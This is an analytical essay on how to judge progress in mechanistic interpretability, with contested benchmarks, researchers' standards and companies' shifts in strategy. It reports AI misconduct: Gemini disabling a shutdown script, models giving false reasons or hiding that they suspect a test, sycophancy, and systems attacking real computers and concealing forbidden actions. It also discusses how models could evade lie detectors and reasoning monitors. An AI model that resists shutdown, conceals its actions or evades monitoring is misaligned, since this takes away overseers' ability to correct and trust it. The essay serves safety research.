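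Internal methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the team began by reading Gemini's written reasoning. The reasoning suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. Once the prompt gave the shutdown priority, Gemini always complied, and the team ended its investigation.

The change to the prompt makes this convincing, since written reasoning alone could be misleading. The result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker preference that affects the model's choice only when instructions conflict. For practical purposes, this was a good enough answer to why the model disabled the script and how to prevent it, and a circuit diagram would have added little.

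### Proxy tasks

The same team recommends choosing a proxy task for every project, meaning an objective task on today's models that gives feedback on progress toward a more distant goal. If the goal is to catch a future scheming model, the proxy might be to find a hidden motive that someone has trained into a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make you believe you were closer to the real goal.

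By this test, SAE reconstruction error was a poor proxy, because the team could lower it without learning whether SAEs were useful.

Optimizing too hard for a proxy task can also mislead researchers. The team's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every lie by a model that plans its deception carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how doing better on their proxy could stop bringing them closer to the goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

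The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction derived from an explanation as a proxy task, even if it has no practical use, provided the understanding it tests matters for safety. Proxy tasks are therefore more compatible with ambitious interpretability than one would expect from contests over steering and classification.

### From few wins to little progress

The negative results support a general argument against ambitious interpretability:

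1. If researchers are making progress in understanding models, their methods should have an advantage on some task.
2. Ambitious methods have shown little advantage over simple ones.
3. So researchers are making little progress in understanding models.

The second premise is well supported for SAEs on tasks where people already know what concept they want. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat baselines would be easier to find. A few exist, including a study they mention in which SAE features were better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, though they consider the task rather niche.

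But the argument works only if "task" means the same thing in both premises. If it includes predicting what will happen when someone replaces the Texas features with California features, the first premise is almost trivially true. Comparisons on steering and classification then don't establish the second premise, because they don't include such tasks. If "task" means something people already want done, the second premise is much stronger, but the first is open to several objections.

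One objection is that understanding may only become useful late. The people who discover a basic theory often can't foresee its uses. Some uses, such as ruling out hidden failures, may also require nearly complete understanding, so a method could improve for years without becoming useful for them. Smith and colleagues disagree, at least about SAEs, arguing that a tool that will eventually help with ambitious goals should already make something new possible. That is a reasonable expectation for a tool, but less so for a goal that requires nearly complete understanding. The objection only explains how there could be progress without useful results, so someone who thinks there has been progress needs other evidence, such as confirmed predictions.

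Another objection is that unsupervised discovery has no obvious baseline. A probe needs examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while an SAE can reveal one that nobody was looking for, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a period. They then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed it, since the probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

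The researchers found the baseline after using the SAE to learn what to look for. A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed dataset without telling them what was wrong with it, and let only one group use an SAE.

The case for SAEs is stronger on a grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues checked some of its labels and found that about a quarter disagreed with the majority verdict of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the corrected labels considerably better than a probe trained on the original ones. The probe could also help find the errors, but its training included the faulty labels, while the SAE learned its feature without them.

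The strongest objection to these contests is that they reward performance instead of understanding. In AxBench, a method that counts words detected concepts with an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.695 for SAE features with their published labels. Counting words doesn't involve the model, so a score on this test can't show how well anyone understands the model. If researchers were rewarded only for such scores, they would build better classifiers but might learn nothing about how networks work.

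This objection is not a defense of every ambitious method. When SAE features locate a variable no better than raw coordinates do, SAEs fail at something close to their purpose. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but many of the negative results still count against SAEs.

### When the comparison is fair

The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. A company choosing a filter for harmful requests should use the classifier that performs best, even if it reveals nothing about the model. But researchers who claim to have found a model's own concepts should compare their features with other candidates for those concepts, such as neurons, raw coordinates and random directions.

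A fair comparison also gives both methods the same information and effort. A linear probe learns from labeled examples, and an SAE doesn't. Defenders of SAEs sometimes add that one SAE covers thousands of concepts, while each probe covers one. This argument is stronger for discovery, since AxBench took its list of concepts from SAE labels. It is weak on cost, because AxBench's examples cost less than \$0.00006 each. At 144 examples per concept, training data for 16,000 concepts would cost under \$140.

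The simple method must also work in the situation that matters. Reading Gemini's reasoning solved the shutdown case because Gemini had written down the conflict affecting it. A model will not always do this. Some of Zhong and colleagues' Pando models gave false reasons for their decisions. Anthropic's auditors have also found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested when it had written nothing about that suspicion.

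If written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what models compute, this baseline will weaken, and internal methods will become more valuable even if they don't improve. An internal method could then beat the baseline without anyone understanding models better. To tell whether the method itself has improved, researchers would have to keep a fixed set of older models and check whether its score on them has risen.

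## Which standards proponents and skeptics accept

Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks ambitious interpretability is making good progress, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is skeptical. Both would measure progress in much the same way, by replacing parts of a model with people's explanations of them and checking how much of the model's performance remains. They disagree mainly about how to interpret the results.

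### Who accepts what

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao proposes two kinds of test. One tests descriptions of features by replacing the real activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. The other tests circuits by causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Both tests require that the model's performance not degrade. An explanation doesn't have to be useful to pass. Gao was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

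Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris debated Neel Nanda in late 2023 in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt's rough threshold for large models was explaining 99% of performance. The two skeptics also wanted explanations to yield surprising predictions, and they wanted any claim that an explanation was useful to be backed by a serious comparison with other methods. They would accept supporting interpretability for a while before it could compete with those methods.

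Nanda defended the field in that debate. On December 1, 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now judges projects by their performance on proxy tasks, including tests of predictions, and considers baselines crucial for anyone proposing a new method. Nanda had earlier commented on Bushnaq's page that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

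According to Nanda's team, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic likes to explore a question freely and uses objective tasks as a final check, because he doesn't find them very helpful before then. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

In 2025, Amodei, Lindsey's chief executive, set the more demanding goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This standard applies to audits of real models, but Amodei gave no number for "reliably" or "most".

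Chris Potts wants interpretability to help with a real incident. His example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it from the model's behavior, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. Potts writes that he would feel convinced interpretability could work for safety if it had played a meaningful role in this case. He rejects the broader charge that interpretability never improves models, and credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

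Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to DeepMind's announcement by saying that he had been skeptical for years and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of his list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He didn't say in the comment what result would count as success.

In the table, a dash means that the person states no view in these writings.

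| | Share explained | Accurate descriptions | Interventions | New predictions | Audits and real cases | Advantage over simple methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Yes | Yes, tested by substitution | Yes, causal scrubbing | — | — | Not required |
| Greenblatt and Shlegeris (2023) | Yes, about 99% | Yes, scored by compute explained | Yes, causal scrubbing | Yes | Doubtful if the behavior is planted | Yes, for claims of usefulness |
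| Nanda's team | Not by itself | — | Yes, if predicted | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new methods |
| Lindsey | — | — | Yes | — | As a final check | — |
| Amodei | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Potts | — | — | — | — | Yes, a real case | — |
| Hendrycks | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Nobody in the table rejects intervention tests, and the two most technical camps, Gao's and Greenblatt's, agree on the first three columns.

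### The level reached or the trend

Gao counts each move to a stricter test as progress. The skeptics judge interpretability by the level it has reached, and they have a specific reason for requiring such a high one.

In the 2023 debate, the skeptics pointed out that GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model whose activations have been replaced by averages. They estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, even when the baseline is a program that predicts words from their frequencies, which performs better than the averaged model. Explaining 90% of its performance might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and safer models already had.

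The last few percent matter because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Suppose the word-frequency program has a loss of 7 and the model has a loss of 2. Preserving 98% of the difference gives a loss of 2.1. Under the illustrative scaling law from the discussion of effective compute, this is like training with a seventh of the compute. Preserving 99% is like training with a little over a third of the compute.

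Nanda called this point compelling but had two objections. First, a better model's advantage may come from a few crucial places rather than from being slightly better everywhere, and an explanation could cover those places without reaching 98% overall. Second, some of the lost performance may come from the test itself, since any ablation gives later layers unusual inputs. The skeptics doubted the second objection, because an explanation that is importantly wrong would cause the same damage.

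The level of the score matters more for safety than its trend, because an improvement from 30% to 50% could come entirely from explaining things that GPT-2 can also do. Nanda proposed measuring how much of the performance difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is explained. The skeptics replied that this only rescales the score and doesn't settle how high it has to be. That is true, but a team could no longer raise its score by explaining things that GPT-2 can do, so a rising trend would be much better evidence of progress.

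### Who has to make the case

One of the skeptics said researchers can justify a line of research by showing improving performance on some task or by giving a clear argument that the work will eventually be useful. The skeptic was concerned about work that had neither. Nanda suggested at the time that it might be enough for the work to seem promising and for researchers to get some feedback from reality.

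His team is now stricter. It suggests that researchers explore for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then try to show that their insights help with a proxy task, even one chosen afterward. If they can't find such a task after a genuine effort, the team considers that a bad sign.

Gao mostly accepts the demand for feedback. He says that a healthy field needs good feedback and that ambitious interpretability gets it from scores for features and circuits, so he meets the first condition if measures of understanding count as a task. He is less cautious about the second condition, and argues that research is for making big bets with big payoffs, even if full understanding turns out to be impossible.

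A commenter on DeepMind's announcement went further and questioned the demand itself, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption. Such lists leave out the fields that stayed irrelevant, so they don't show that a dismissed field is likely to succeed.

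DeepMind's researchers concede that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They want some people to do it, but think too many interpretability researchers already do because the work is so appealing. They also admit they can't easily tell how many researchers really work on complete reverse-engineering.

Who bears the burden of proof should depend on the claim. A low standard is enough to justify funding some ambitious work, which hardly anyone discussed here opposes. One of the skeptics in the 2023 debate called it a reasonable bet, and DeepMind's team says the work need not stop. Someone who claims that the work is succeeding, or that it should receive most of the field's effort, has to provide evidence, and the possibility of an unforeseen payoff doesn't count as evidence.

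### Small models and planted behavior

Gao's plan starts with small models. He thinks researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 if they could study a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. An approach could therefore help even if it never worked directly on a frontier model.

He acknowledges that he can only guess that his team's methods, which rely on specially trained models, will extend to existing ones. He also acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole sparse model are "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits his team isolated. The published circuits therefore make even the small models they came from look more interpretable than they are.

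Nanda's team doesn't rule out work on toy models, GPT-2 small or models with deliberately planted flaws, but it wants such work to have an especially convincing link to a safety goal. All three are artificial enough that a researcher could end up studying quirks that don't generalize. The team endorses audits of models with planted motives, which have such a link.

The skeptics see a harder problem with planted behavior, because neither detecting it nor missing it would be conclusive. Suppose one team trains a model to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals, and another team tries to detect this. If the first team may use only ordinary training on examples, its model might be easier to read than one that came to scheme naturally. If the first team may do anything, it can optimize the model to defeat the second team's tools, so they may fail even though they would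 have caught a natural schemer.

This is a good reason not to treat a detection rate from planted behavior as the rate for real models, but a weaker reason to ignore comparisons between tools, especially if several ways of planting the behavior give the same ranking. Researchers can check the claim in Gao's plan that explaining one model makes the next larger one easier to explain as they go. If it holds, explaining small models counts as progress toward frontier models, but if each new size takes as much new work as the last, it is mostly progress on small models.

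### What partial understanding can do

DeepMind's team thinks some of a network's structure is readable and accounts for the main factors behind its behavior, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. In its view, interpretability has succeeded by finding the readable part and has made little progress on the rest. If the readable part is enough to solve a problem, the team is willing to ignore the messy rules or put limits on what they can do.

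That works better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The skeptics argued in 2023 that scheming could be in whatever an explanation leaves out. They doubted that even a complete explanation would settle the matter. If the explanation were a huge program, people might understand each variable and still not foresee how the parts interact. One of them thought it unlikely that evidence from reverse-engineering would ever lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten.

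Reducing the odds of scheming by a factor of ten would still be valuable, since it would lower a 10% chance to about 1%. The best tool in AuditBench would reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.4, even if it never raised a false alarm. So even under the skeptic's limit, ambitious methods could provide far more reassurance than that tool, though not enough to prove a model safe.

Amodei and Nanda disagree about reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives reasons to think interpretability will never be truly reliable, though he isn't very confident of this. He still sees value in partial methods for early transformative systems, which should be easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones. Even for those early systems, interpretability probably wouldn't be his first choice, because monitoring a model's written reasoning seemed easier.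 According to Lindsey, written reasoning has lost some of this advantage since 2025 because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Is full understanding unattainable?

Gao compares ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, a program that lets a programmer inspect software while it runs. Without one, programmers add commands that print a few values, and each experiment reveals little. With one, they may see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. A commenter on his post asked what the goal is beyond debugging, and argued that each way of making it precise fails:

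1. A particular person could answer any question about the AI system without handing the question to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold it all.
2. The person could answer any one question, given plenty of time, by looking only at the relevant parts. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires understanding all of it.
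3. The person could give a well-supported answer that falls short of proof but is more robust than anything from pragmatic methods. Self-repair makes this hard in practice, as do attention heads that push against the model's answer. And if the goal is this modest, the commenter asks, why not call it pragmatic interpretability?

The commenter liked most of the research and wanted it to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems in the future. But the commenter objected to promoting the work by describing how good an impossible result would be.

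Another commenter gave the fullest answer in the discussion, defending ambitious work by what it would allow developers to do. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then optimize against it. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops reacting, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. This limits how useful these methods can be. A deeper explanation of why the model lies could help developers correct the cause, and might also be harder for the model to evade under the same kind of training.

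That gives the third version of the goal a distinct meaning. An ambitious explanation should remain accurate after developers act on it, whereas many pragmatic tools come with no such guarantee. The reply doesn't defend the first two versions, but it doesn't have to. The Alignment Research Center avoids those two versions differently, by accepting explanations that no human can read.

However, the reply depends on the unproven assumption that deeper explanations are harder to evade. The commenter says only that they "may be". Developers could test this by training some copies of a model against a probe and others against a circuit-based monitor, then checking which monitor still detects the behavior. Until someone shows that deeper explanations are harder to evade, the objection is strong against Gao's stated goal of fully understanding networks, but not against his program of replacing weak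 explanations with stronger ones.

Another participant, a mathematician, raised a possibility between the second and third versions, in which researchers find a good explanation for each region of possible inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. That would be enough for many safety purposes if the regions covered everything a model could encounter, but showing that they did would be the hard part.

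### Does usefulness show understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measuring interpretability against black-box methods leads researchers to neglect understanding. Internal methods take more resources to use, so the surviving projects are those that beat the baseline, whether or not they explain anything. It cites natural language autoencoders as failing by both measures. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had.

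The skeptics in the 2023 debate agreed with part of this. Nanda asked what they would think of an explanation that covered 20–60% of a behavior and led to a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. They were interested in the application, provided someone compared it with other methods, but said it would be little evidence for the explanation, since a mediocre explanation can suggest a good idea.

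So neither camp should treat a successful tool, such as the SAE features that helped Anthropic's auditors, as proof of understanding.

Potts gives usefulness a larger role. He thinks the best interpretability techniques tend to be those people can use to improve models directly, and he wants researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. He acknowledges that this could narrow the field. His standard makes sense for choosing projects, but it measures understanding only if the improvement depended on the explanation being right. One way to check is to give the same improvement procedure a plausible but wrong explanation and see whether it still works.

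### What the companies did

Within about a year, two of the largest interpretability teams at AI companies moved away from trying to understand networks completely.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team gave two kinds of reason for shifting away from near-complete reverse-engineering. AI was advancing quickly, which created new safety problems to study. The team had also reviewed the field's record and found real but partial successes, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach". The team could not rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with more time, and it denied that it needed to prove itself useful to Google.

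Anthropic's update followed on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, and that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The first reasons he gives concern present needs:

- **Monitoring.** Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box monitoring may therefore miss more, which makes it urgent to improve tools that read activations.
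- **Investigations.** Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team hasn't abandoned basic science. It continues to study how models think and generalize, including at levels of description other than individual components.

OpenAI reportedly explored buying Goodfire, a company better known for optimism about full understanding. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored \$5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested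 in the work of Cammarata, whose essay had claimed that most neurons are understandable. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The assignment is also pragmatic, although Goodfire's researchers may use what they have learned about neurons to do it.

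These moves may reflect more than the teams' views on whether ambitious interpretability works. DeepMind's move was partly a judgment on that question, because the team cited the field's record. But its central argument also relied on AGI possibly being fairly close, and a team in a hurry will stop work that needs ten more years even if it expects that work to succeed.

Anthropic's move is weaker evidence about tractability, judging by the reasons Lindsey puts first. Suppose a team under this much pressure would have a 90% chance of changing course if full understanding were impossible, and a 75% chance if it were ten years away. Its change of course would then raise the odds of impossibility by a factor of only 1.2. The move is stronger evidence about the near future, because if Anthropic's researchers had expected full understanding within 18 months, the growing need to know what models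 are thinking would have been a reason to continue.

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are evidence of demand, but they don't show that Cammarata's claims meet Gao's or Greenblatt's standards. A price above \$5 billion suggests that OpenAI's leaders wanted help explaining what their systems do, though a buyer can value a company for its staff, tools or prospects.

### Tests that would change minds

The most useful part of the 2023 debate was a list of results that would impress the skeptics. The skeptics discussed several of these results with Nanda, who was then arguing for the ambitious program and has since moved closer to their position.

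In one proposed test, researchers would explain why a chat model refuses some requests, then use the explanation to write prompts that look completely innocent but make the model refuse. The skeptics thought strong results of this kind would probably be the best in interpretability by far, and Nanda said he would be excited too. Success would also answer the complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that researchers mostly explain behavior after the fact and have shown little ability to predict it.

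Another began with a planted behavior with a rare and slightly complicated trigger, such as a model that writes in a sad tone when a text contains incorrect code. Investigators would have to find the trigger from the model's internals and construct an example. Nanda thought this might be feasible with good SAEs, by looking for unexpected connections to a feature for sadness.

The hardest proposal was to choose a task that small models can't do, such as difficult exam questions, and find a small circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one. Researchers would also have to explain what the circuit's parts do, since a short list of components isn't an explanation. Shlegeris expected the attempt to fail. Nanda found the question interesting but was not very optimistic either.

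The table combines these proposals with the standards others have set. "Yes" means that at least one proponent and one skeptic have endorsed the test, counting Nanda in 2023 as a proponent.

| Result | Endorsed by | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations simulated from written explanations preserve nearly all of a model's performance | Gao, Greenblatt and Shlegeris | Yes |
| An explained circuit preserves nearly all of its performance under causal scrubbing | Gao, Greenblatt and Shlegeris | Yes |
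| An explanation of refusals leads to innocent-looking prompts that the model refuses | Greenblatt and Shlegeris, Nanda | Yes |
| Investigators discover a rare trigger from a model's internals | Greenblatt and Shlegeris, Nanda | Yes, if simpler methods do worse |
| A small, explained circuit preserves 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one | Greenblatt and Shlegeris, Nanda | Yes |
| Interpretability plays a meaningful role in solving a real problem | Potts, Nanda's team | Only as evidence of usefulness |
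| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | Amodei | No; Nanda doubts that it is possible |

Proponents and skeptics agree more about thresholds than their argument over partial scores suggests. Gao asks for explanations that don't degrade performance at all, a standard at least as strict as Greenblatt's 99%. If someone met that standard on a large ordinary model, both would have to count it as a major success.

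Proponents have said much less about what would count as failure. Nanda said in 2023 that he would be notably less optimistic if someone convinced him that 99% was necessary. Gao allows that full understanding may be impossible, but he names no result that would make him give up on it. This omission matters because, under his rule of moving to stricter tests, researchers can fall back on a weaker test whenever they fail a strict one. To give skeptics a fair test, proponents would have to say in advance how long scores on a fixed test could stay flat before the approach counted as stuck.
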